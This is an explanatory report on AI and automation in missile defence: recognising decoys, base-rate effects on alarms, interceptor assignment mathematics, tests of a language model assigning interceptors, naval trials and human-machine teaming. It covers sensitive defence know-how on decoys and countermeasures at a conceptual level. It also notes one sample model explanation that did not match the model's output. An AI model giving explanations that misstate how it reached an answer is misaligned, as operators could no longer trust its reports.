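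A classifier converts sensor measurements into a probability for each kind of object it was trained to recognise. It learns from labelled examples and can combine many weak clues, whereas an engineer writing fixed rules would have to choose a threshold for each clue.

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey of ways to recognise false radar targets, describes neural networks that output a probability for each type of deception and so need no separate detection threshold. A crew still needs a threshold for deciding when a probability justifies an alarm. The probabilities usually add up to 100 per cent across the known classes, so the network assigns an unfamiliar object to one of those classes, sometimes with high probability.

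### Is it hostile?

Both sides in a war may fly the same model of aircraft, so recognising the type does not show whose it is. IFF (identification friend or foe) picks out friendly aircraft by a coded reply that outsiders cannot easily produce.

A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but failure to reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. A silent aircraft may be an airliner without military codes, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or wrongly set. Suppose there are 200 friendly aircraft and one enemy in the sky, 2 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to answer, and the enemy does not answer. Four friendly aircraft and the enemy will be silent, so only one in five silent aircraft is hostile.

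Crews therefore also consider where the aircraft came from, whether it is following an air route, whether it is climbing or descending, and whether it answers radio calls. Each of these clues can be misleading, as in the mistaken shootdowns described in later sections. Small drones often carry no IFF equipment, which is a serious problem when both sides fly them. A ballistic missile's launch point and predicted impact point usually show whether it is hostile.

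### The same alarm on a quiet day and in a mass attack

How far a crew should trust an alarm depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how common hostile tracks are. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The table shows the average results for 1,000 tracks on a quiet day and 1,000 in a mass attack.

| | Quiet day | Mass attack |
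|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 5 | 500 |
| Other tracks | 995 | 500 |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 4.95 | 495 |
| Other tracks flagged | 9.95 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 99% |
| Hostile tracks missed | 0.05 | 5 |

The general rule is:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio of the two rates is 99. On the quiet day the odds before an alarm are 5 to 995, and multiplying them by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 2 after an alarm.

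A crew that fired at every alarm on the quiet day would shoot at two harmless objects for every hostile one. To make 99 per cent of those alarms correct without missing more threats, designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20,000. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates would be a much cheaper way to reduce false alarms. If both sensors flagged a track, it would be hostile 98 per cent of the time, provided that their errors were unrelated. That condition could fail if, for example, an airliner far off its route misled both sensors.

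On most days there are no hostile tracks, so any alarm is false. The same applies to warnings of nuclear attack, where a false alarm could be far more dangerous.

In the mass attack, checking each alarm takes time and gains little. But the classifier misses five hostile tracks and wrongly flags five others, which might be friendly aircraft returning to base. Jamming, debris and aircraft on unusual routes make tracks harder to classify, so its error rates may worsen. If the false-alarm rate rose to 5 per cent, 95 per cent of alarms would still be right, but the number of wrongly flagged tracks would rise from 5 to 25. An evaluator therefore needs the number of mistakes as well as the percentage.

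Alarms are hardest to judge at the start of an attack, because the crew does not yet know which column of the table applies. If they wrongly believe that a mass attack has begun, they will treat an alarm as 99 per cent reliable when two out of three alarms are false.

Software can make the same mistake if developers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and other tracks. It may report a 99 per cent probability that a track is hostile when, on the quiet day, the chance is 33 per cent. The formula above can correct the output, but someone must estimate how common hostile tracks are at that moment. A buyer should ask what proportion of tracks were hostile in the training and test data, and who can change the estimate once the system is in service.

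### Finding a warhead in space

In space, most of the objects a classifier must reject come from the missile itself. *MDA Discrimination* (2010), a study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, covers deliberate decoys and ordinary launch debris such as fuel tanks and booster stages. A defence therefore has to distinguish the warhead from other objects even if the attacker does nothing to deceive it.

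Without air to slow them down, a heavy warhead and a light decoy follow the same path, so even accurate tracking of their position and speed does not distinguish them. Air resistance separates them only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead explodes, according to the American Physical Society panel. Until then, the classifier has to rely on how the objects look to radar and infrared sensors.

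The number of interceptors limits how many false alarms the defence can tolerate. GMD has 44, enough to engage 11 objects if it fires four at each. Suppose North Korea launches ten missiles, the larger of the two attacks the panel considered, and each releases one warhead and 20 decoys. To leave enough interceptors for all ten warheads, the classifier can mistake only one of the 200 decoys for a warhead, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. If it also identifies each warhead correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, there is still about a 10 per cent chance that it misses at least one.

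An attacker can make these rates much worse by changing how its warheads and decoys appear to the sensors. It can make decoys resemble a warhead, or vary the appearance of all the objects so that the warhead does not stand out. If warheads and decoys produce the same distribution of readings, any threshold passes the same share of both, so a classifier that keeps 99 per cent of the warheads also keeps 99 per cent of the decoys. More computing power does not help, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the two.

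Flight tests also provide few of the real examples that a classifier needs. The American Physical Society panel counts 20 GMD intercept tests since 1999, 11 of them successful, at $200 million to $300 million each. None of the tests through 2018 included realistic decoys, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019). The panel gives a similar account, but the two sources are not fully independent because the panel's co-chair, Laura Grego, is also affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists.

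When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. In every successful intercept, the sun also lit the target brightly against a dark background. A classifier trained on recordings of these tests would learn to rely on brightness, a clue that an enemy has good reason to remove.

The panel also reports serious weaknesses in the Missile Defense Agency's simulations, the other likely source of training data. The agency built its own models of enemy missiles, and GAO reported in 2018 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them. The Pentagon's testing office found in 2021 that the simulations lagged behind realistic threats in areas including countermeasures and debris.

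The limits of current sensors add to the difficulty. The Sea-Based X-band Radar can observe objects in fine detail, but its floating platform must move into position beforehand, and its field of view is too narrow to cover several missiles at once. The newer Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska can follow several missiles for a long time but resolves less detail. Current kill vehicles also have limited ability to receive and analyse data from other sensors, so the computer that makes the final choice cannot fully use the fused data described in the previous section.

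Comparing readings from radars in different places can expose some kinds of deception. A transmitter that sends back false echoes may produce the same apparent distance or speed at every receiver, while a real object produces different readings at each, according to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*. The comparison does not expose a physical decoy, because the decoy is a real object at the location the radars measure.

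### Would better sensors and AI change this?

The American Physical Society panel, which published its study in 2022 and revised it in 2025, expects US defences to have little capability against even a limited North Korean attack for the next 15 years. It thinks a new interceptor may fix some reliability problems but will not solve discrimination. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) repeated the forecast for GMD after Golden Dome's managers said they would first prepare for limited attacks. Lamb chaired the panel, so the article restates its findings rather than offering a second assessment.

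The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 edition, as Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported. Later that year, the American Physical Society (2022) acknowledged technical errors in the section on boost-phase interception, which is separate from the analysis of midcourse decoys.

The Pentagon's testing office is somewhat more favourable, concluding in 2024 that GMD, with its full set of sensors, had demonstrated that it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The panel accepts that GMD may have some capability against such an attack. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon a country like North Korea could deploy better decoys.

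CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* uses historical examples to argue that reliable decoys are harder to build than critics assume. According to the defence's chief designer, operators in a 1961 Soviet trial could tell inflatable decoys from the real target. An American device that released clouds of radar-reflecting material did not fully hide the warhead in tests. By 1978 the United States had spent about $9.4 billion, in 2024 prices, on its main programme for developing countermeasures and new warhead designs.

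North Korea may be having similar trouble. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video indicated the test had probably failed. The American Physical Society panel cites this test as evidence that North Korea is committed to developing decoys. It also notes that the relevant physics is well established and that Russia or China might sell the technology.

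CSIS's examples show that early decoys often worked less well than their designers hoped, but they do not establish how well a modern decoy would work against GMD. CSIS acknowledges that much of the data needed to judge that is secret. A defender planning for a nuclear attack cannot safely assume that the enemy's decoys will fail, although an attacker who doubts its own decoys may be less willing to launch.

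Combat experience does not settle the question either. CSIS notes that US-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. But Patriot intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where air resistance exposes lightweight decoys. Israel's high interception rate in June 2025 was against missiles that released few if any meaningful countermeasures, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*.

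The Atlantic Council brief argues more broadly that advances in sensors, communications, computing and AI, along with cheaper launches, have made a comprehensive defence "far more feasible". Part of this claim has historical support. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* recounts that early missile defences failed partly because they lacked adequate sensors and computing power. Both have improved greatly, but the CSIS account lists discrimination as a separate cause of failure.

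AI could help if warheads and decoys differ in ways that people and fixed rules miss. A program might combine weak clues, such as small differences in how objects cool or turn, from several sensors over many minutes. An attacker would then need decoys that match the warhead in all those respects at once. The American Physical Society panel thinks lightweight decoys can effectively imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible appearance, but CSIS's history gives reason to doubt that this is easy.

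New sensors could add information that processing cannot recover from the old ones, but they have to be close enough to their targets. The US National Academies criticised an earlier satellite tracking project partly because its satellites would have been too far away to provide useful discrimination data. The Pentagon ended the project in 2013.

Another approach is to attack a missile before it releases any decoys. Wright explains that this is the main attraction of boost-phase defence, but some missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of the engines stopping. An attacker could also launch cheap rockets without nuclear warheads, and the defence might have to commit its interceptors before it could distinguish these from nuclear-armed missiles. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but warn that it will have only seconds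 to identify which apparent launches are decoys or debris.

### Claims and measurements

Companies and officials make larger claims for AI in detecting and identifying threats than their published evidence supports. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) describes Pentagon slides that gave AI a central role in detecting and tracking threats faster. The slides also presented an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it would mean in practice. One attendee said that AI was necessary because the number of missiles could rise from about a dozen to hundreds. Such an increase is a good reason to automate the sorting of tracks, but it is not evidence that AI would label them correctly.

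Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) promotes AI that sorts sensor data in seconds and highlights unusual patterns for operators, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The company also wants its next GMD interceptor to refine its guidance software by learning from flight data. Intercept tests have averaged less than one a year, so the interceptor would have few flights to learn from, and each update would change software that had already been tested.

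Osborn's *Pentagon Surges AI for Golden Dome*, an article based on an interview with the defence company Elbit America, claims that AI could distinguish targets from decoys by comparing sensor readings with a vast database. That could work well for missiles the defender has observed many times. But the database would contain no example of a new decoy, and the closest match might be a warhead or a harmless piece of debris.

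Academic researchers generally use simulated echoes to measure how accurately radar classifiers tell warheads from decoys, because recordings of the real objects are mostly secret. If the training and test echoes come from the same simulator, a score of 99 per cent is weak evidence that the classifier would work on real objects. In a harder test, a separate team that knew how the classifier worked would try to defeat it with types of decoy absent from the training data.

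## Choosing which interceptor goes to which threat

After deciding which tracks are hostile, a missile defence system has to rank them (threat evaluation) and divide a limited stock of interceptors among them (weapon-target assignment). Computers do both calculations well, but the results depend on numbers that people supply in advance, including the value of each defended place.

### Which threats matter

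Software ranks threats by estimating where each one will land, how soon, and what it would hit. Iron Dome, the best-known example, has defended Israeli towns against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks a rocket soon after launch, and its computer predicts the point of impact. If that point is in open ground, the battery does not fire at the rocket. This saves interceptors, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, far more than many of the rockets, and can run out in a large attack.

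Small tracking errors matter when assigning interceptors because they shift the predicted impact point. If air resistance is ignored, a rocket launched at 45 degrees has a range of v²/g, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket with a range of 10 km therefore reaches about 313 m/s and flies for 45 seconds. Because the range depends on the square of the speed, a 1 per cent error in speed moves the predicted impact point by 2 per cent of the range, or 200 m.

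Suppose the software predicts that a rocket will fall 400 m short of a town. If the standard error of the prediction is 200 m, the rocket has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the town. If the standard error is 400 m, the chance is 16 per cent. More radar measurements would reduce the error, but waiting for them leaves less time to intercept. Someone has to decide in advance how large a chance justifies firing an interceptor, and someone has to draw the map of protected areas. If a new housing estate is missing from the map, the software treats it as open ground.

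Ignoring some rockets also affects how to read a success rate. Suppose an enemy fires 100 rockets, of which 32 are heading for towns. The software identifies 30 of these as threats, and the battery stops 27. The defence can claim a 90 per cent success rate against the rockets it engaged, but it stopped only 84 per cent of those that threatened a town. An evaluator needs to know how many rockets landed in protected areas, including any that the software ignored.

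The most dangerous missile may not be the most urgent. A missile that will hit an airfield in 60 seconds may be more dangerous than one that will hit a depot in 20, but the battery may have only a few seconds left to fire at the one heading for the depot. If the battery can guide only one interceptor at a time, it may do best to fire at that missile first. A single threat score can hide this, so the operator also needs to see how long the battery has left to fire at each missile.

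Aircraft and cruise missiles can turn, so their current course does not determine where they will strike. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes an older rule-based method for aircraft. The software draws a circle around each defended site and extends each aircraft's course as a straight line. If the line crosses a circle, the software calculates how long the aircraft will take to reach it, and updates the result as the aircraft's speed and direction change. It combines this time with estimates of capability, based on factors such as the aircraft's type and weapons, and of intent, based on factors such as its heading and altitude. Heading is poor evidence of intent, because an airliner whose normal route crosses the circle would score as if it were approaching to attack.

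### The assignment problem

The usual goal is to minimise the expected loss. If every interceptor has the same chance p of hitting, and its success does not depend on the others, then all n interceptors fired at a threat miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected loss is the sum over all threats:

expected loss = V₁ × (1 − p)^n₁ + V₂ × (1 − p)^n₂ + …

Here V₁ is the value of what the first threat would destroy and n₁ is the number of interceptors fired at it. The total number of interceptors fired cannot exceed the number available.

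Suppose a defence has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and faces two missiles heading for different sites. The table shows the expected loss for every way of dividing all three interceptors between the missiles, first with the sites valued at 10 and 4 and then at 20 and 1.

| Interceptors at first and second missile | Expected loss, values 10 and 4 | Expected loss, values 20 and 1 |
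|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 4.27 | 1.54 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.36 | 6.09 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.11 | 20.03 |

If the two sites are valued at 10 and 4, the best choice is to fire two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second. If they are valued at 20 and 1, the best choice is to fire all three at the first missile, which leaves the second site undefended. The only difference between the two cases is the values, which people set before the attack.

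The exact values often matter less than this suggests. Two and one remains the best split as long as the first site is worth between 1 and about 11 times as much as the second. Above that ratio, it is better to fire all three interceptors at the first missile. The threshold depends on the hit probability, falling to 4 if each interceptor hits half the time and rising to 100 if each hits nine times in ten. An evaluator can vary the values and hit probabilities to list the sites that would lose their defence after a small change, and whoever approved the values should see that list.

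### Two assumptions that can change the answer

The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently. Suppose that one time in ten a shared fault, such as a bad track, makes every interceptor fired at a threat miss, while a single interceptor's overall hit rate is still 0.7. Two interceptors then both miss 14 per cent of the time instead of 9, and three all miss 11 per cent instead of 3. With sites valued at 20 and 1, the expected loss is 3.19 for the two-and-one split and 3.20 for firing all three at the first missile. An optimiser that assumed independence would choose to fire all three, leaving the second site undefended without reducing the expected loss.

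The formula also adds up losses by threat, so it overcounts them when several missiles are heading for the same site. Suppose two missiles are heading for site A, worth 10, and one for site B, worth 6. Any missile that gets through destroys its site, and the defence has two interceptors. The formula counts A's value twice, so it recommends firing one interceptor at each of the missiles heading for A. But A survives only if both interceptors hit, which happens 49 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 5.1 for A plus 6 for B, or 11.1. Firing both interceptors at the missile heading for B reduces the expected loss to 10.54, even though it gives up the more valuable site.

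Naeem and colleagues call the threat-by-threat approach "subtractive" and the approach that counts surviving sites "preferential". They warn that the subtractive approach fails when there are many threats per site, and that the preferential approach is very sensitive to input errors. The same example shows the effect of such an error. If one of the missiles heading for A is a decoy, the best plan is one interceptor for each real missile, with an expected loss of 4.8. A defence that had given up A would still lose 10.54.

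### Why exact answers become slow

Three interceptors can be assigned to two threats in eight ways. With ten of each, there are ten billion possible assignments, which a computer checking a billion a second would go through in ten seconds. With 20 of each, it would need about three billion years. Good software can rule out most assignments without checking them, but *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete in 1986, so nobody knows a method that avoids this rapid growth in computing time in every case.

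The problem is easy to solve if all the interceptors are interchangeable, because the software can assign them one at a time, each to the missile where it most reduces the expected loss. With sites valued at 10 and 4, the first interceptor saves 7 if it goes to the first missile and 2.8 if it goes to the second, so it goes to the first. A second interceptor there would save only 2.1, so it goes to the second missile instead. The third goes to the first missile, where it saves 2.1 rather than 0.84. This gives the same two-and-one split as checking every option.

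Choosing the best interceptor for each missile in turn can fail to minimise losses when interceptors differ, for example because their launchers are in different places. Suppose two missiles threaten separate sites, each worth 10. Interceptor X has a 0.9 chance of hitting the first missile and a 0.8 chance of hitting the second, while interceptor Y has chances of 0.8 and 0.1. Software that starts with the first missile assigns X to it and leaves Y for the second, for an expected loss of 10. Swapping the interceptors reduces the expected loss to 4. According to Naeem and colleagues, most semi-automated systems of the time worked target by target.

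If each interceptor takes a different threat and every pairing has a fixed score, the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best assignment. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of interceptors, so with twice as many it takes about eight times as long. Exact methods for harder cases have also improved, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on solving large cases in seconds. A seller who claims that only AI can assign interceptors fast enough should therefore have to show how it compares with these methods.

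### Firing together or one at a time

A defence can fire two interceptors at a threat together, or it can fire one, check the result and fire the second only if the first missed, a method called shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of a hit, both methods let the threat through 9 per cent of the time. Firing together always uses two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot needs the second only 30 per cent of the time and so uses 1.3 on average. Against ten threats, shoot-look-shoot would save seven interceptors on average.

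The saving depends on having time for a second shot. In the earlier example of a missile approaching a base at 1 km/s, allowing for a second shot cut the time for the first decision from 20 seconds to 4. A defence with less time has to fire its interceptors together or accept a single shot. If there is time for a second shot, a defence can also mix the two methods by firing one interceptor and then, if it misses, two together. This reduces the chance that every interceptor misses to 2.7 per cent and uses 1.6 interceptors on average. Firing three at once gives the same protection but always uses three.

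The check must also be reliable. Suppose it is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction. If it shows a hit after a miss, the defence does not fire again, and the share of threats that get through rises from 9 to 11 per cent. If it shows a miss after a hit, the defence wastes an interceptor, but with both kinds of error included, average use rises only from 1.3 to 1.34 interceptors per threat. The first kind of error is therefore much more serious, and a buyer should ask for the two error rates separately.

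### Simple rules over several rounds

When there are many threats, the defence must decide after each check which interceptors to assign to which threats. Chen and colleagues, at the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, studied how well simple rules handle this problem. In their model, a defence fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round, then learns which threats survive. Some threats are harder to hit than others. The team used no machine learning.

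The team compared the rules with the exact optimum, which they calculated by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from every situation the defence could reach. This takes so much computing that they did it only for two to seven threats, with one to three interceptors per threat in each round. With seven threats and 21 interceptors per round, there are 128 possible sets of surviving threats and 296,010 ways to divide the interceptors in the first round alone. With 30 threats, there are more than a billion possible sets of survivors.

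The simplest rule spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible over the surviving threats and ignores how hard each threat is to hit. On average, it came within 15 per cent of the optimum in every setting tested, and it is optimal when all threats are equally hard to hit. "Greedy" rules, which take difficulty into account but plan only one round ahead, came within about 1 per cent of the optimum when matched to the goal.

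Someone has to set the goal before software can choose a plan, because different goals can favour different plans. In one of the paper's examples, four interceptors face two threats, and a single shot misses the first threat 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. Firing three at the first and one at the second wastes the fewest interceptors on threats that are already destroyed. Firing two at each gives a better chance of destroying both in the first round, 43 per cent rather than 39. A commander who expects another attack may prefer the first plan, while one defending a single ship may prefer the second.

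Concentrating on the hardest threat is not always best either. In another example, the defender has three interceptors per round against four threats. A shot misses one of the threats 80 per cent of the time and each of the other three 40 per cent of the time. The best opening is to fire one interceptor at each of the three easier threats and none at the hardest. With different probabilities, the best opening leaves the easiest threat for later.

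In cases like the ones Chen and colleagues tested, a learned method could improve on the greedy rules by only about 1 per cent on average. But they prove that the greedy rule for destroying every threat by a deadline can do arbitrarily badly compared with the optimum when there are many easy threats and many extremely hard ones. Their model also assumes that every check is correct, that the supply of interceptors in each round never runs down and that all threats matter equally. The greedy rules require an estimate of how likely each shot is to hit, which may be only a guess for a new missile. The even-spreading rule does not require this estimate, so it is a useful baseline for any learned method.

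### Learned assignment and language models

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can make assignment faster. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike*, Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro (2023) trained such a program for a simulated attack. They reported near-optimal results about 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver, which ran out of memory on large cases.

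*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, instead tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model released in 2024. At intervals, software sent the model a text listing the distance and closing speed for each interceptor-target pair, the time before each target reached its site, the threat levels, each site's priority and the previous assignment. The model had to reply with a row of numbers giving a target for each interceptor. The software checked the format, prompted the model again if the reply was unusable and switched to a conventional solver after repeated errors.

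The researchers report one simulated case, in two dimensions, with ten interceptors, ten targets and three sites. The interceptors were already in the air and the targets did not manoeuvre. All ten targets were intercepted within 290 seconds, and each query took one to two seconds. The researchers compared the language model with the Hungarian algorithm, mixed-integer programming (a more flexible exact method) and an auction method in which interceptors bid for targets. They say all three performed about as well as the model but give no figures.

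The test was easy, which limits what it can show. With ten interceptors and ten targets, it is close to the case that the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The printed procedure also uses that algorithm to make the first assignment, although the text allows a random start too. The instructions then told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. Against targets flying straight, a program that repeated the assignment it was given might have done just as well. A harder test would start from a bad assignment, include manoeuvring targets and fewer interceptors than threats, and measure the expected loss over many cases.

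Autenrieb and Ostermann claim that the language model is easier to interpret and needs no preset weights. But the explanation in their sample reply describes a reassignment of interceptors 4 and 8, when the assignment is identical to the previous one. They present the reply as an example of a possible response, so it may not be real output. Still, the mismatch shows why an operator should not treat an explanation as evidence of how the software reached its answer.

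A person still has to give each site a priority, and the language model then weighs priority against distance and time in a way that nobody has written down. With a conventional optimiser, an inspector can read the weights and calculate when the answer will change. It may be more useful to have a language model turn a commander's written priorities into proposed values, which a person checks before an optimiser uses them. Autenrieb and Ostermann suggest combining the two kinds of software in future work.

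### STARTLE and SYCOIEA at sea

The Royal Navy tried two decision aids on warships in May 2021, during Exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland. The ships were the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, and the trial used a supersonic missile threat, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. Scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research body, led the programme.

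STARTLE, a decision aid built by Roke, gives live alerts and recommendations to sailors monitoring the aircraft and missiles around the ship, according to UKAuthority's *Royal Navy uses AI in at sea exercise*. SYCOIEA, a separate aid built by CGI, evaluates threats and assigns weapons. Scott (2021) reports in the defence publication Janes that it does this both for a single ship and for a whole force. Doing it for a force requires the ships to share a set of tracks.

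The published claims about the results are favourable but general. The UK government says the AI improves early detection. Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, HMS Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, told the Royal Navy (2021) that seeing the two aids help the crew against a live supersonic missile was "truly impressive". He also said this was the first test of AI against live missiles, although there had been earlier experiments. Alasdair Gilchrist, the programme manager, said the laboratory could already prove that the AI worked and welcomed the chance for sailors to use it.

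These statements show that the software ran on warships and that people involved in the trial liked it, but not how often its recommendations were right or how much time it saved. To judge STARTLE, a buyer would need to know how many threats crews missed and how many false alarms they had, with and without it. To judge SYCOIEA, the buyer would need to compare the expected loss from its assignments with the expected loss from the crew's own choices and from a simple rule such as spreading interceptors evenly. How well either system works also depends on whether operators question bad recommendations.

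### How much to automate

The Naval Postgraduate School project by Jones and colleagues shows how time pressure can push a defence towards more automation than its designers think is safe. The team rated 17 decision points by how likely an error was and how much harm it could do. It then chose a level of automation for each on a ten-point scale, from a person doing everything to software acting alone. Collecting data was low-risk, so the team automated it fully. The riskiest decisions were checking whether friendly forces were too close and selecting the attack, so for these the software would only offer options and a person would choose.

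With these settings, the defence failed in all 1,000 simulated runs of the scenario that allowed 9.72 minutes. The missile arrived while the crew was still selecting the attack. Jones and colleagues then raised the level of automation for six decisions, including the friendly-forces check, the choice of attack and the order to fire, and the defence succeeded in all 1,000 runs. At the new levels, software would act unless a person stopped it in time, or would act with even less human involvement. They conclude that a defence probably has to accept more risk to respond to such a threat.

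That conclusion depends on assumed decision times. The team divided the 58.65 minutes available in its slowest scenario by 17 and used the result, about three and a half minutes, as the time a person needs for each decision. For full automation, it divided the 1.51 minutes of the fastest scenario by 17. The fully automated defence succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs of that fastest scenario, but this figure mostly reflects the time the team assigned to each step. Real crews might make some decisions much faster than three and a half minutes and others more slowly.

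The simulation also assumed that the defence always detected the missile and that every interceptor hit. With only one threat at a time, the defence never had to choose between sites or save interceptors for later. The team recommended studying simultaneous engagements and measuring how long people take to decide. Without those studies, the project is better evidence of which decisions designers should time than of how many they should automate.

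## Dividing the work between operators and machines

The simulation by Jones and colleagues tested how much to automate, but not how people and software would work together. Designers have to decide which steps the software does alone, what the screen shows, whether the operator gets one recommendation or several, how the software displays uncertainty, and what happens if the operator does nothing. These choices affect how often crews catch the software's mistakes and reject its good advice.

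### Which steps to automate

Fusing tracks and predicting impact points takes far more arithmetic than a person can do in seconds, so there is little reason to do either by hand. Deciding whether a silent aircraft is an attacker or an airliner with a broken radio takes little arithmetic and may depend on information the software does not have, such as what an air traffic controller reports by telephone.

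Automating the early steps gives the crew more time and leaves the firing decision with them, but it also makes them depend on what the software passes on. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" can approve or reject the shot but cannot check the label. A system that identifies targets automatically may therefore give the operator little real control, even if the operator decides whether to fire.

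Automating the later steps as well may be the only option when the crew has 2.5 seconds. It is easier to justify against rockets and small drones, which carry nobody, than against anything that might be a crewed aircraft. But nobody then checks for errors from earlier steps before the interceptor launches.

A battery can also divide the work differently for different targets, for example by firing automatically at short-range rockets but waiting for approval before firing at aircraft. This lets the operator concentrate on the decisions where a mistake would be most serious. But the crew must know which mode is on. If they think the system needs their approval when it is set to fire automatically, they may not discover the mistake until an interceptor launches.

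### What the screen shows

The experiment closest to missile defence came from the US Navy's research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) also cite the opposite mistake, in which the commander of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless before it attacked his ship.

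According to Hutchins and colleagues, a crew with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and infer its intent. Most of these are ambiguous on their own. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between. The direction in which a variable is changing is often more informative than a single reading. With several aircraft on the screen, an operator soon has too much to remember.

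Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe a prototype display in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. In earlier tests with standard equipment, experienced teams confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered descending aircraft as climbing, and kept their first judgement of a track after new information contradicted it. The prototype addresses each of these errors. An arrow shows whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and a side view replays its path. A timeline lists the planned responses, when to take them and which ones the crew has already taken. Another panel shows the evidence for and against the current assessment and its assumptions, such as that the aircraft is carrying a weapon.

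Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier, similar version with eight expert Navy teams in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts and little time, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in a balanced order. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also sent fewer messages to clarify the situation.

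These results support showing trends and evidence instead of raw numbers, but eight teams is a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own design. They could not measure which panels helped. A full assessment would also need to count defensive actions against harmless aircraft, because a display that made crews readier to act could increase those too. The designers dropped one panel, which showed how closely a track matched a known type of threat, after the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

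More evidence also takes longer to read. An operator with 20 seconds can perhaps read three or four short items, so the screen should show the items most likely to change the decision first. An operator with 2.5 seconds will read almost nothing, so the evidence panel is then useful mainly for reviewing the engagement afterwards.

### One recommendation or several

A single recommendation is quick to check, but it can hide how close the alternatives were. In the earlier assignment example with a shared fault, two plans had almost the same expected loss, but one left a site undefended. A commander would probably want to see both. Comparing several options takes longer, and the operator may not notice that they all rest on the same mistaken track.

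The US Air Force has tested option-generating software in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week trials that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Software developers build tools there alongside the officers who would use them. The second trial, in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon to attack a given target. Six company teams and one military team took part, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The software answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par" with theirs. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

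That is about 300 solutions per problem. An operator who gave each one five seconds would need 25 minutes to read them, so in practice the software's ranking determines which ones the operator considers. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, says the tools ranked the options and in most cases gave reasons. A long ranked list may work much like a single recommendation if operators rarely look past the top.

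Officials have given different figures for the same trial. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force says the software took about 8 seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said it was 16 times faster. Claude also said the software produced ten options and people produced three, which is far less than a thirtyfold increase. The officials may have been counting different things, but none of these accounts explains the differences.

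Claude added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", citing its proposal to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. An experienced officer would probably notice such a problem, but only by checking each option against conditions the software had ignored, which takes up some of the time the software saved.

The third trial, with Canadian and British officers, tested the planning of whole sequences of action. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, Henley reports that people took 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable, while the best software took under a minute and 97 per cent of its plans were viable. This compares the best tool with typical human performance. Henley does not give the number of operators, explain who judged the plans, or report a score for people using the software, the arrangement the Air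 Force intends to use.

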